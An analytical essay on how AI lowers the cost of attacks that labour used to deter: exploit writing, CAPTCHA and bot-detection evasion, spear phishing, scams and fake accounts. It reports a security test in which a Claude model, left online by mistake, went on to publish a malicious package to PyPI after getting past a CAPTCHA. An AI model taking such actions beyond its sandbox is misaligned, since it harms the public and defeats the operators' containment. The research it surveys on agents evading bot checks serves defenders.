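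In *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (404 Media, October 2026), Koebler reported that reverse engineering video games had always been "brutally difficult" and that AI was now doing it with ease. According to *Le site « decomp.dev » dédié à la rétro-ingénierie des jeux*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, it previously took many specialists years of joint work.

The site announced in October that it was closing. According to VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026), it complained that "bad actors" were abusing the hobbyists' openly shared projects and that AI had broken the community side of the work, so it did not close simply because the work had become easy.

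Games are also an unusually good case for AI. In matching decompilation, software can automatically compare the rebuilt game with the original, so an agent can keep trying until the two match. Somebody looking for a security flaw in a closed program usually has no such check, but they don't need to rebuild the whole program, and roughly correct code may be enough to find a mistake. Deliberately obfuscated programs are harder to analyze, and the Anthropic tests don't cover them.

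Cheap reverse engineering could help defenders too. The wholesaler probably has no source code for its 1990s purchasing program, and the company that wrote it may no longer exist. Carlini and colleagues urge organizations to plan for a serious flaw in old software that nobody supports. Rebuilding enough of the code to fix such a flaw used to be far too expensive for a business like the wholesaler, but it may soon be affordable.

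### Why a fix reveals the flaw

A patch shows where the flaw was, and Carlini and colleagues call it "a roadmap to the bug." Anyone can read the changed lines of an open-source program. With closed software, an attacker has to compare the old and new versions of the compiled program, so easier reverse engineering speeds this up as well. Security engineers call a flaw an N-day if it is publicly known and has a fix that many systems haven't installed yet. Carlini and colleagues believe that N-days cause a large part of the real harm from software flaws.

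Owners have still had some time to install a fix, because a skilled researcher needed days or weeks to turn the fix into an exploit. Carlini and colleagues tested whether that is still true. They gave Claude Mythos Preview a list of 100 known memory flaws in the Linux kernel, reported in 2024 and 2025. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and, for each, tried to write an exploit that would give an ordinary user full control of the machine. More than half of these attempts worked. One of the more difficult exploits took less than a day and cost less than $2,000.

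In a few cases the model referred to published explanations of how to exploit a flaw, so memory may have helped. The researchers doubt that memory explains the results, because the model wrote equally sophisticated exploits for previously unknown flaws. The two exploits they describe in detail depend on a setting that most well-protected machines turn off. All the exploits in this test require an account on the machine, which an outside attacker would first have to obtain.

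The loss of time affects some owners much more than others. Suppose an attacker used to need 14 days to write an exploit and now needs one. A company that installs fixes within 10 days used to be safe and is now exposed for nine days. A company that takes 90 days was already exposed for 76 days and is now exposed for 89. Infosecurity Magazine, citing the ratings firm Moody's, reported in October 2026 that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch. If that is right, the delay before exploitation never gave a typical owner much protection, and owners who patch fairly promptly lose the most. Slow owners are also worse off because it becomes practical for attackers to write exploits for many more flaws.

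By the free-labor test, this delay offers no protection, since it consists entirely of the time an attacker spends working. The obvious response is to install fixes faster, and Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes security teams that now aim to have a fix running within two hours of a flaw's publication. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites and other online services, thinks this won't be enough. Checking that a fix doesn't break anything can take a day, and skipping the check may let through mistakes worse than the original flaw. When Cloudflare let an AI model write fixes, a few repaired the flaw but broke something else. Cloudflare, which sells products for this purpose, would rather see systems built so that an unpatched flaw does less damage.

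### The backlog of unfixed flaws

Owners can't install a fix until somebody has written it, and AI now finds flaws much faster than people fix them. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing has used the company's models to search for flaws in important software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger, which listed 217 flaws as fixed in November. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a further 4,866 had gone to maintainers, the people who look after the software.

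The ledger undercounts the fixes. Anthropic (2026) reports that maintainers have released fixes for 629 of the 5,087 flaws it has told them about. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two counts and found that the ledger's 217 fixes are just the part of the 629 that it marks as "fixed". VulnCheck also emphasized that the ledger had gained only 15 fixes since September. Over about the same time, Anthropic's broader count rose by 208, from the 421 that VulnCheck's researcher had noted in September (Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities and Anthropic sells the models, so neither is neutral.

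The backlog is growing on either count. Openwall (2026) preserved figures from May showing 1,596 flaws reported and 97 fixed. Reported but unfixed flaws therefore rose from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500 in just over five months, even though maintainers were fixing a larger share of reports.

Some reports in the backlog describe nothing an attacker could use. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic sent 3,225 others straight to maintainers, some of whom had asked for unchecked reports. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, assessed 25 of 34 published reports, rejecting 19 and rating the other six low severity. Across the ledger in September, Anthropic's model had rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same findings. VulnCheck had seen attackers exploit two of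 the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic.

Somebody still has to read each report to find out whether it matters. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step", and it has confirmed some flaws that it hasn't yet had the capacity to report. An attacker can skip most of this work, because they need only one flaw that works and can ignore the doubtful ones. A maintainer has to deal with all of them and avoid breaking the program for its users.

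Keeping unfixed flaws secret gives some protection until they are patched, but other people can find them too. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. Other people probably found at least some of those independently, and a criminal with a similar model could find the same flaws without telling anybody. The large number of reports is also reducing secrecy. Since late October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, where attackers can read them.

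More staff and better reports might shorten the wait. Anthropic noted in May that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. Cornelißen's site runs its own small AI-assisted search, which checks each finding and includes evidence that the maintainer can reproduce. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. It averages about eight reports per project, close to Anthropic's average, so the careful checking may well have helped get the flaws fixed. But the two groups of projects are very different, and the comparison comes from the people who run the smaller program.

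Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws from January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). In April it had allowed up to 135 days before publishing the details. A shorter period leaves less time for somebody else to find the same flaw in secret, but Anthropic may publish the details before a maintainer who can't keep up has released a fix.

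## Tests and limits that keep automated visitors out

An attacker doesn't always need a security flaw. Suppose the wholesaler also has a public website where shops check prices and place orders. A competitor could copy the entire price list, and a thief could try thousands of stolen passwords on the login page or open hundreds of fake accounts. Any visitor may look up a price, try to log in, or open an account, and only the repetition does harm. The wholesaler can't require a secret from new visitors, so it tries to make repetition difficult for programs while keeping a single visit easy for a person.

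The best-known test for keeping automated visitors out is the CAPTCHA. *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) describes its premise as economic rather than cryptographic, because the task should take little effort for a person and a lot for a program. When Johannes Ullrich, dean of research at the cybersecurity college SANS.edu, chose a bot check for a site that scrapers were copying, he similarly wanted one that would take more effort to bypass than the data was worth. A CAPTCHA is therefore a labor-based defense by design, unlike the wholesaler's old purchasing screens.

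### What each layer measures

| Layer | What it measures or demands | What it costs an automated visitor |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle CAPTCHA | A correct answer about pictures or text, or pieces moved into place | Skill and a few seconds of attention |
| Behavior and browser scoring | Mouse movement, typing rhythm and properties of the browser | Looking like an ordinary person's session |
| Address reputation | The past record of the visitor's network address | An address with a clean record |
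| Rate limit | The number of requests from one address or account in a given time | Waiting, or more addresses and accounts |
| Changing page layout | Nothing, but it breaks programs written for the old layout | Finding the right button again |
| Computational puzzle | Proof that the visitor's device has done a calculation | Processor time |

Puzzles for people and changing layouts depend mostly on attacker labor. Address reputation depends on scarce identities, rate limits on waiting, and computational puzzles on money, so automating labor should affect them less. Scoring is harder to classify because passing as a person takes labor, but a score can also reflect a browser's history, which effort alone doesn't supply.

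Scoring visitors is now more common than giving them puzzles. Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Gates*, searched the landing pages of about 350,000 popular sites for four bot-detection products and found at least one on 35,786 of them. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 accounted for 67% of these sites. It gives each session a score between 0 and 1 without showing a puzzle, and the site decides what to do about low scores. The older reCAPTCHA v2, which can show a grid of pictures, accounted for 25%, and Cloudflare's Turnstile, which checks the browser in the background, for 5%.

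The real numbers are higher, because sites usually put these products on login and checkout pages, which the search didn't cover. The industry analyst AIMultiple adds that products that run on the server may leave no script for such a survey to count.

### The price of a solved CAPTCHA

Attackers could pay people to solve CAPTCHAs long before AI agents existed. In *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010), Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues studied services that send puzzles to low-paid workers and return the answers within seconds. The cheapest services charged about $1 per thousand puzzles, and some workers earned about half that. The researchers concluded that the best way to judge a CAPTCHA is to compare the price of solving it with what an attacker can earn from whatever it protects.

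Ousat and colleagues list 2026 prices for seven services that mix human workers with software. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) gives costs for two AI systems from 2025 that rely on general models such as GPT-4o.

| Solver | Price per 1,000 puzzles |
|---|---|
| Human workers, cheapest services, 2010 | about $1 |
| Seven commercial services, 2026 | $0.10 to $5.00 |
| Two systems built on general AI models, 2025 | $24 to $130 |

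The market price of CAPTCHA solving has hardly moved in sixteen years. The general AI models were more expensive and less reliable, with success rates of roughly 61% and 64% on their respective sets of puzzles. Both systems used models that are now old, so a current one may well be cheaper. Even so, it was low wages, rather than agents, that made CAPTCHA solving cheap by 2010.

Agents matter more when a CAPTCHA interrupts a longer job, where solving it would be a minor expense. At the 2025 prices, solving it would add 2 to 13 cents. An attempt at one of the office tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* cost at least $2.40 on average in June 2026.

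A low price can still deter some abuse. At $1 per thousand solves, a CAPTCHA adds a tenth of a cent to each attempt. That is enough to deter an attacker who wants a page of prices worth a hundredth of a cent, but not one who wants an account that sells for a dollar. The cost per success rises when most attempts fail. If one stolen password in a thousand works, a thief pays an extra dollar for each account they get into. hCaptcha (2026), which sells CAPTCHAs, makes a similar argument that they raise attackers' costs and slow attacks down. The company has an interest in saying so, but the argument is sound for low-value targets.

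Ousat and colleagues tried the seven solving services on their own test sites. The services got past puzzle-based defenses 100% of the time, but averaged only 23% against reCAPTCHA v3, which gives visitors no puzzle to solve.

### Conflicting measurements of AI agents

Whether a general AI agent can solve the puzzles itself is less clear, because the published results range from under 10% to 90%.

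The usual starting point is *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, May 2025), a set of 225 CAPTCHA puzzles of 20 modern types. People solved them 93.3% of the time. The best agent, which used OpenAI's o3, managed 40.0%, and most of the others scored between 5% and 25%. Each agent apparently attempted only one puzzle of each type. If so, 40% means eight puzzles out of 20, and a few lucky answers could have changed the ranking.

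A year later the best score was much higher. Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL* (short for "Humanity's Last Line of Verification"), tested eight models in June 2026 on ten families of puzzles in simulated web pages. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, averaging 90.0%. Its score fell to 79.2% when distracting content surrounded the puzzles, and to 62.0% on harder versions of five families. The weakest model, Qwen-Max, averaged 9.4% even without the distracting content.

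*HLL* also included a stricter test, in which a correct answer counted only if the agent's clicks and drags matched the way the puzzle was meant to be solved. On the eight puzzle families with this check, Claude Opus 4.6's score dropped from 88.0% to 23.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 45.0%.

*CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, September 2026) tested models on 4,000 puzzles of 20 types, giving them only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. People solved 94.1% of the puzzles. Three commercial models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4) scored between 49.4% and 69.2%. A much smaller open model scored 11.4% at first and 71.7% after training on similar puzzles.

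| Test | Date | Best result without special training | Human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | May 2025 | 40.0% (o3) | 93.3% |
| Song and colleagues, answer only | June 2026 | 90.0% (Claude Opus 4.6) | not given |
| Song and colleagues, answer and process | June 2026 | 45.0% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | not given |
| Zhang and colleagues | September 2026 | 69.2% (best of three commercial models) | 94.1% |

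Salman and Bicakci's figure of 85.4%, also from September, doesn't belong in the table because it is the share of single pictures that their system labeled correctly in an offline test. The pictures came only from reCAPTCHA v2 and showed 16 kinds of object, such as buses and chimneys. A typical puzzle has nine pictures. If all nine had to be right and the errors were independent, the system would solve only about 24% of puzzles (0.854⁹). That estimate is probably too low, because the offline pictures were more ambiguous than those in live puzzles, but accuracy on single pictures can still be much higher than the share of puzzles solved.

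More importantly, the system improves with use. After roughly two puzzles' worth of examples, it recognized taxis, a category new to its fast component, 96% of the time. It recognized boats only about 48% of the time, because boats vary more and few pictures were available. In a simulated year, the site altered its pictures every month to confuse the system, and the system recovered every time. Site owners therefore can't assume that bots that fail today will still fail next month.

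### A capable model stuck on a puzzle

In September 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of several security tests that had gone wrong. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to attack a fictional company while cut off from the internet, but a configuration mistake left it connected. The model spent much of the session trying to publish a malicious program on PyPI, a public index of Python software, which required an account.

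Capelouto (2026), in *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too*, reports that the model was stumped by the registration's CAPTCHA, which required picking the shape that didn't match the others. According to a Gizmodo account quoted by Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, the model went over the same images so many times that the puzzle expired. At one point, the model struggled to recognize that the puzzle had opened in a new window.

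The model did eventually register an account and publish its program, which PyPI removed within an hour, though press coverage treated the episode mainly as a comic failure. The CAPTCHA added friction that delayed the model but did not stop it. The model also spent hundreds of actions finding an email address that PyPI would accept, and some email providers required a phone number first.

Schneier mentioned this story alongside unofficial reports that GPT-6 Astra had finished all 48 levels of a browser game made of CAPTCHA-like puzzles, and wrote that it was hard to know what to believe.

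### Why the results differ

Both stories could easily be true, because a model that solves 90% of puzzles still fails one in ten, and a single transcript is almost no evidence of its success rate. Success also depends heavily on the kind of puzzle. In *HLL*, Claude Opus 4.6 read distorted text correctly every time but clicked icons in the right order only 55.5% of the time.

Some low scores may reflect the agent's tools more than its abilities. Luo and colleagues connected their models to browser-use, a popular program. Zhang and colleagues point out that it can't perform some of the fine movements that puzzles require. In another test, every agent that used it scored zero on 6 of 18 puzzle types. The 40% score from May 2025 therefore partly reflects the program's limits.

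Agents also fail for reasons unrelated to vision. Before training, the small model in *CaptchaArena* averaged 56.6% on the four puzzle types that submit automatically, but at most 0.5% on each of the 16 types that required pressing a submit button. It usually didn't finish those. Claude Mythos 5's confusion over the new window looks like a similar failure. Training largely fixed the problem in the small model, so defenders shouldn't count on this weakness lasting.

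An early version of the trained model solved 70.5% of puzzles on one attempt and 86.0% within five. If it had the same chance on every puzzle, it would have solved 99.8% within five attempts (1 − 0.295⁵), so some puzzles must have been consistently hard for it. On a real site, though, a failed visitor often gets a different puzzle, which may be easier.

These scores matter little to a criminal who can buy answers for a fraction of a cent. They matter more for ordinary agents that run into a CAPTCHA during a job. The best models of mid-2026 seem to have solved most puzzles, but not reliably.

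### Scoring the browser and the behavior

The drop in *HLL* from 88.0% to 23.8% suggests that agents often reach the right answer without behaving like a human, which is encouraging for systems that score behavior. However, Song and colleagues wrote the rules for their simulated pages themselves, and real products use other signals. In 2025 a ChatGPT agent passed Turnstile's check without being given a puzzle, according to the news site ITC.ua, although Turnstile analyzes mouse movements and click timing as well as the browser.

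Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compared five bot detection systems, including Proof of Human, which the company sells. The test ran 150 automated sessions against each system, split equally between simple scripts, browser automation tools and AI agents. Detection rates ranged from 33% to 87%, and Proof of Human came first. The systems that used both behavior and device signals did better than those that relied mainly on the device.

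Roundtable acknowledged that it hadn't measured how often each system flags real people by mistake. This is a serious gap, since a system that flagged every visitor as a bot would have scored 100%.

The overall rates can also hide differences between kinds of bot. Because the sessions were split equally among the three kinds, a system could catch every script and automation tool, miss every AI agent, and still score 67%. A single "bot detection rate" therefore depends heavily on which bots the tester chose.

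Scoring also differs from a puzzle in that it can require most of an attacker's work up front rather than on every attempt. Ousat and colleagues found that once an agent met the conditions that reCAPTCHA v3 looks for, the check added no measurable effort to further attempts. An attacker who makes a million attempts therefore spends almost no effort on the check per attempt, much as the work of developing an exploit is spread across its uses. The researchers ran their own test sites, where nobody was watching for a sudden flood of similar visitors. A real site could notice the volume even if each visit looked normal.

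### Rate limits, addresses and page layouts

A rate limit allows each address or account a certain number of requests in a given period and then makes it wait, whether a person or a program is using it. If a wholesaler's price list has 50,000 pages and each address may load 100 pages an hour, copying the list from one address takes 500 hours, or about three weeks. With 100 addresses it takes five hours.

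Better AI doesn't change that calculation. The cost of addresses protects the price list, and reputation checks are meant to keep that cost high by flagging addresses with a bad record. These checks work imperfectly because attackers can rent addresses that ordinary households also use. Blocking such an address may also lock out customers who share it.

Cheap labor does weaken rate limits in one way, because an agent can wait between actions at almost no cost, while a person doing a slow job has to be paid to sit at a screen. DataDome, which sells bot detection, describes someone using Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, to register fake accounts. Comet sent one request every 6 to 8 seconds, slowly enough to avoid the site's rate limits but fast enough to send about 12,000 requests a day. The limit did cap the damage, but a site that expects only a few dozen new accounts a day would need a much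 stricter one.

Changing a page's layout costs an attacker money only if the attacker's program depends on the old layout. A traditional scraper looks for a price at a fixed place in the page's code, so a redesign breaks it and a programmer has to repair it. If a scraper covers 200 sites that each change once a month, and each repair takes two hours at $50 an hour, its owner pays $20,000 a month for repairs.

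A new layout hardly slows an agent that reads the screen, as with the rearranged purchasing screens. But having a model read every page costs much more than running a script. At one cent per page (an invented figure), copying the wholesaler's list would cost $500 each time. A scraper's owner would do better to keep the script and have a coding agent repair it after each redesign, for perhaps a few dollars. Either way, most of the $20,000 disappears. Frequent redesigns also annoy customers and can confuse the screen readers that blind visitors use, so the defense may no longer be worthwhile.

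### Computational puzzles

A computational puzzle requires work from the visitor's device instead of the visitor. In a common version, the site sends a random number, and the device must find a second number such that scrambling the two together gives a result that starts with n zero bits. The best known method is to try one number after another, which takes 2ⁿ tries on average, or about a million for n = 20. The site can check the answer with a single calculation.

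Computational puzzles pass the free-labor test because neither cheap labor nor a smarter agent shortens the calculation. Their weakness is that computing is cheap. If a puzzle keeps a processor core busy for two seconds and a rented core costs 4 cents an hour, a thousand puzzles cost about 2 cents to solve, far less than the $1 it cost to solve a thousand CAPTCHAs in 2010.

*"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (Laurie and Clayton, 2004) explains why making the site's puzzles harder fails. The paper examined a proposal to stop spam by requiring a calculation for every email. Laurie and Clayton found that the puzzle would have to be about as hard to make spam unprofitable as it would to limit spammers who used hijacked computers and paid nothing for processing. Using records from a large internet provider, they found that puzzles that hard would also have prevented many honest senders from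 sending their usual amount of mail.

The same objection applies to websites. An honest visitor may have an old phone, while an attacker can rent fast servers or steal computing time on other people's machines. A puzzle hard enough to cost the attacker a meaningful amount could make the phone's owner wait for minutes.

Site owners have nevertheless returned to these puzzles, largely to stop scrapers that load huge numbers of pages. Cap (2026), a free product marketed for this purpose, reports a billion solved challenges in the first quarter of 2026. In the examples on its website, ordinary browsers pass in about two or three seconds. At two seconds each, a billion challenges would total about 63 years of waiting, some of it by honest visitors.

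To stop email spam, a puzzle had to be hard enough to make each message unprofitable, whereas a site overrun by scrapers may only need to slow them down or send them elsewhere. Many simple scrapers also never run the code in a web page, so they fail the puzzle without attempting it. Part of the protection therefore depends on their owners not having done the work to adapt them, and that part will shrink as coding agents make that work easier. Cap combines its puzzles with browser checks, which suggests that its maker doesn't expect the puzzles alone to be enough.

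The puzzle adds very little to the cost of running an agent that uses a website through the screen. Reading a page and deciding where to click may take several cents of computing, and solving the puzzle adds a few thousandths of a cent.

### When the automated visitor is a customer

All these defenses date from a time when a site could treat an automated visitor as unwelcome unless it was a search engine or something similar. With consumer agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, that assumption can cost a site sales. A shopkeeper might ask one of them to reorder paper cups from a wholesaler every month, and if the wholesaler's site blocks the agent, it loses the order.

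Businesses are already adapting to AI agents as customers. Fortune (2026) reports that agents' share of monthly API calls at the brokerage firm Alpaca rose from single digits in late 2025 to 30% in early 2026. About a quarter of developers now design APIs mainly for agents, and more than half name unauthorized access by agents as a security concern. HUMAN Security (2026), which sells bot protection, found that automated traffic was growing eight times faster than human traffic and that AI systems were taking part in online commerce.

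Manic (2026) writes in *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* that websites never used to have to separate whether a visitor is a person from whether an agent is allowed. Better bot detection answers only the first question. Suppose that 1,000 automated visitors reach the wholesaler's site, of which 600 are customers' agents and 400 are hostile. A system that detects and blocks 95% of them turns away 570 customers' agents along with 380 attackers. Improving detection to 99% turns away 594 customers' agents. Greater accuracy makes this error worse because the system measures whether a visitor is automated, not whether it is allowed.

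Puzzle CAPTCHAs may even screen out the wrong visitors. Roundtable noticed that many AI agents refuse to attempt a CAPTCHA, although most solved them easily when they tried. An agent that follows its maker's rules may stop at the wholesaler's puzzle and abandon the purchase, while a criminal's program buys the answer for a tenth of a cent.

Blocking particular products doesn't solve the problem either, because Comet, the browser in DataDome's account of fake registrations, also does ordinary shopping for its users. Amazon has sent Perplexity letters objecting to Comet's activity on its store. hCaptcha, which cites the dispute, argues that legitimate agents should identify themselves. That would help sites that want to welcome them, but a simple claim of identity is easy to fake, and an honest agent has little reason to identify itself to a site that will then block it. Proposals for signed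 agent identities are meant to address the faking. TechSpot's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Edge, and Firefox to tackle bot traffic* (2026) describes one effort to replace CAPTCHAs altogether.

In the meantime, the wholesaler could base its rules on what visitors do rather than on whether they are human. Any visitor could look up a few hundred prices a day and reorder goods to an address already on file. Opening a credit account or changing the delivery address would require further checks. A customer's agent could then do nearly everything the customer wants, and a hostile agent would face the same limits even if it passed for a person. The drawback is that new customers, who have no record with the wholesaler, would face the strictest checks on their first order.

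## Protections that rely on the effort of dealing with one person at a time

A thief who wants a wholesaler's money may find it easier to fool a clerk than a computer. An email that mentions last week's late delivery and names the right driver is more convincing than a general one, but the thief has to find out those details first. This has protected most people, because few thieves thought they were worth the effort. The need for similar effort has also kept fake respondents out of opinion polls and hidden the identities of people who write online under false names.

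### Researched phishing emails

Phishing messages falsely appear to come from someone the recipient trusts, usually to get them to click a link or give up a password. Spear phishing tailors the message to one recipient. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry finding that spear phishing makes up only 0.1% of phishing emails but is linked to 66% of data breaches.

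Attackers rarely used this method, despite its effectiveness, because it took so much work. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) timed themselves researching four people by hand and writing to each. This took about 34 minutes per person, or about $28 of labor at $50 an hour. Their AI tool did the same job for roughly four cents per person. If we assume, for illustration, that one message in 100 leads to a payment, a thief spends $2,800 per payment working by hand and $4 using the tool. Working by hand therefore makes sense only against people who can lose thousands of dollars, which is the targeting problem Herley described.

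Two trials measured how many recipients clicked the link in each kind of email.

| Trial | Generic email | Personalized by AI | Targeted email written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 volunteers, 2024 | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| About 7,700 people at a university, 2026 | 3.9% | 10.0% | 24.2% |

AI and human experts got similar results in the 2024 study, but the experts sent the same email, written to suit any student, to their whole group of about 25. The volunteers had also told the researchers their university and field of work, which helped the AI find the right person. A journal published the study in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, but its models date from 2024.

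Czybik and colleagues ran a harder test during a university's security training. Their system started with only an email address, ran openly available models on the researchers' own computers, and found public information about fewer than half of the recipients. Its emails cost about 3 cents each, or 30 cents per click. Emails written by people were much more effective, but if each took $28 of labor, as in the 2024 timing, a click would have cost about $117.

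Extra personal detail helps attackers less than these figures might suggest. In *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), 180 US workers rated AI-written phishing emails that drew on four levels of information about them. Each added level raised the average rating by only 2.4 points out of 100, and wrong or vague details made people suspicious. Among people who said they wouldn't click, those who saw emails with more personal detail were less likely to report them and more likely just to delete them, which is bad for an employer because a report can warn everyone else. The workers knew the emails were fake, so their answers may not match what they would do at work. In another user study, *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), people also found AI-written emails less suspicious the more personal they seemed.

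These trials measured capability, and it is much less clear whether real victims now lose more. Francia and colleagues note that crime reports count phishing in different ways and can't reliably show whether it is becoming more targeted. Phishing reports to the FBI rose from around 115,000 in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023, but most of those years came before ChatGPT, so the rise is weak evidence about AI's effect.

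AI models that can read messages with little human effort help defenders too. In tests by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. But 18 emails are too few to show that false alarms are rare, because a filter that wrongly flagged one legitimate email in ten would still have about a 15% chance of flagging none of them (0.9¹⁸).

### Frauds that take weeks of conversation

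In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer builds an emotional relationship with the victim over weeks of text messages, then persuades them to put money into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficking survivors forced to take part. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff found victims and won their trust. A few senior specialists took over when it was time to extract the money.

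Like the Nigerian email scammers, these operators save time by dropping anyone who seems poor, skeptical or slow to reply. This has protected many people who would eventually have fallen for the scam.

The gangs have started to automate the work. All 34 insiders the researchers interviewed about AI from late 2024 onward reported using ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. But the researchers heard of no operation that had fully automated the trust-building stage. Insiders said this was mainly because trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI. Most arguments about labor-based defenses rest on the assumption that labor is the main expense of an attack, but these gangs kept that expense low by forcing people to work. The interviews ended in 2025, so the cost comparison may have changed since.

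Gressel and colleagues also ran a trial in which 22 volunteers chatted for a week with two partners, both presented as human, though one was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded about ten volunteers (46%) and the person about four (18%). The trial suggests that AI can do the long middle part of a scammer's job. It doesn't show that AI beats an experienced scammer, because the human partners had only six hours of training and the two partners recommended different apps.

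This is stronger evidence than the phishing trials because it includes criminals' actual use of AI. But the interviews don't show how many more victims the gangs reached or how much more money they took.

### Searching a victim's files

Ransomware attackers usually make the same demand of every victim, although many people have data they would pay more to keep private than to recover. Finding that data used to require an attacker to read through each victim's files. Carlini and colleagues used half a million emails from 150 employees of the energy company Enron to test whether language models could do this reading.

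An older tool that searches for sensitive data found slightly more than 300 passwords for $1.50, and just under 70% of the items it flagged were real passwords. Language models found over 600 for $60 to $100, and more than 95% of the items they flagged were real. Somebody would have had to weed out about 130 false finds from the older tool's results and about 30 from a model's. The researchers estimated that the models were worth their higher price if a password was worth more than 40 cents.

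The difference was greater in other languages. When the researchers translated a sample of the emails into Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin, the older tool found only 21 passwords in each, while the models' results varied by no more than 6% between languages.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reading each employee's mail as a whole, also found that one employee was having an affair with a coworker, which no search for passwords or card numbers could have revealed. It was the only model that found the affair reliably. Running it on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars, or a few tens of dollars per employee.

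The exact counts don't apply today, because people email passwords far less than they did in 2002. Models also did badly when secrets were rare. Of a million random web images, one model flagged 210 as financially sensitive, but only 12 of those were. The researchers didn't blackmail anyone, so their results show what a model can find but not how often victims would pay.

### Fake accounts and phone numbers

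Many platforms check new accounts by texting a code to a phone number. To open a fake account, an attacker therefore needs someone to fill in the form and get past any CAPTCHA, as well as a number that can receive the code. Agents can take over the form-filling, but the attacker still has to get the phone number.

*Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, from the University of Cambridge, describes an index of what vendors charge for these phone verifications. The table uses the index's average prices for the year to July 2025. The table's figures for registering one account, 50 cents of human labor or 5 cents of an agent's computing, are invented to show what agents change.

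| Country | Phone verification | Total with human labor | Total with an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $5.43 | $4.98 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $3.74 | $3.29 |
| United States | $0.26 | $0.76 | $0.31 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $0.60 | $0.15 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $0.58 | $0.13 |

On these assumptions, agents make a fake account 75% cheaper in the UK but only 8% cheaper in Japan. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID. The example probably overstates the savings from agents, since large vendors already automate account creation.

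Prices also differ between platforms, averaging 10 cents worldwide for X and Instagram but $1.02 for WhatsApp. A low price can be misleading, because many numbers don't work. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% with another. Much of the gap came from platforms recognizing and blocking virtual numbers, which are cheaper than physical SIM cards.

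Agents may matter more after registration, when an account has to behave like a person. A 2022 study found that about ten euros would buy 90,000 fake views or 200 fake comments on a typical post. A comment cost 450 times as much as a view, perhaps partly because somebody had to write it. Language models can now write comments for very little money, and a network of 1,140 accounts on X used AI to hold automated conversations, according to the University of Cambridge.

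The index tracks prices and stocks, so it doesn't measure how much harm fake accounts do. Verification prices for Telegram and WhatsApp rose by an average of 12% and 15% in the month before national elections, which suggests political campaigns were buying, but no evidence links those purchases to AI. In April 2025 the UK passed a law against SIM farms, the banks of phone cards that vendors use. If the law works, it will make verification more expensive, which is a cost that agents don't reduce.

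### Keeping AI out of surveys

Researchers and pollsters pay people small sums to answer questions online and add trick questions to catch bots and inattentive respondents. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 such checks. Its answers were also consistent with each other. For example, the rent it reported matched its supposed income.

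A few fake answers can change which candidate leads in a close poll. If a candidate leads by 2 points in a poll of 1,600 people, the lead is 32 people, and 33 added fake answers for the rival would reverse it. Westwood found that in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, between 10 and 52 fake answers would have changed which candidate was ahead.

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) objected that passing one survey is much easier than lasting in a panel that tracks its members' devices and behavior over time. One co-author works for the survey company Prolific and another used to advise it, but their objection is fair. Westwood himself noted that fake respondents would need accounts and that the pollster would have to select them.

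Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), a different group from the makers of CaptchaArena, checked how common AI respondents are in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 tests and kept the five that best separated AI agents from 211 people who took the survey in person. Only 2.4% of those people failed at least one of the five. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6.0% at Prolific to 41.0% in a sample from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Prolific's rate was not clearly different from the in-person rate.

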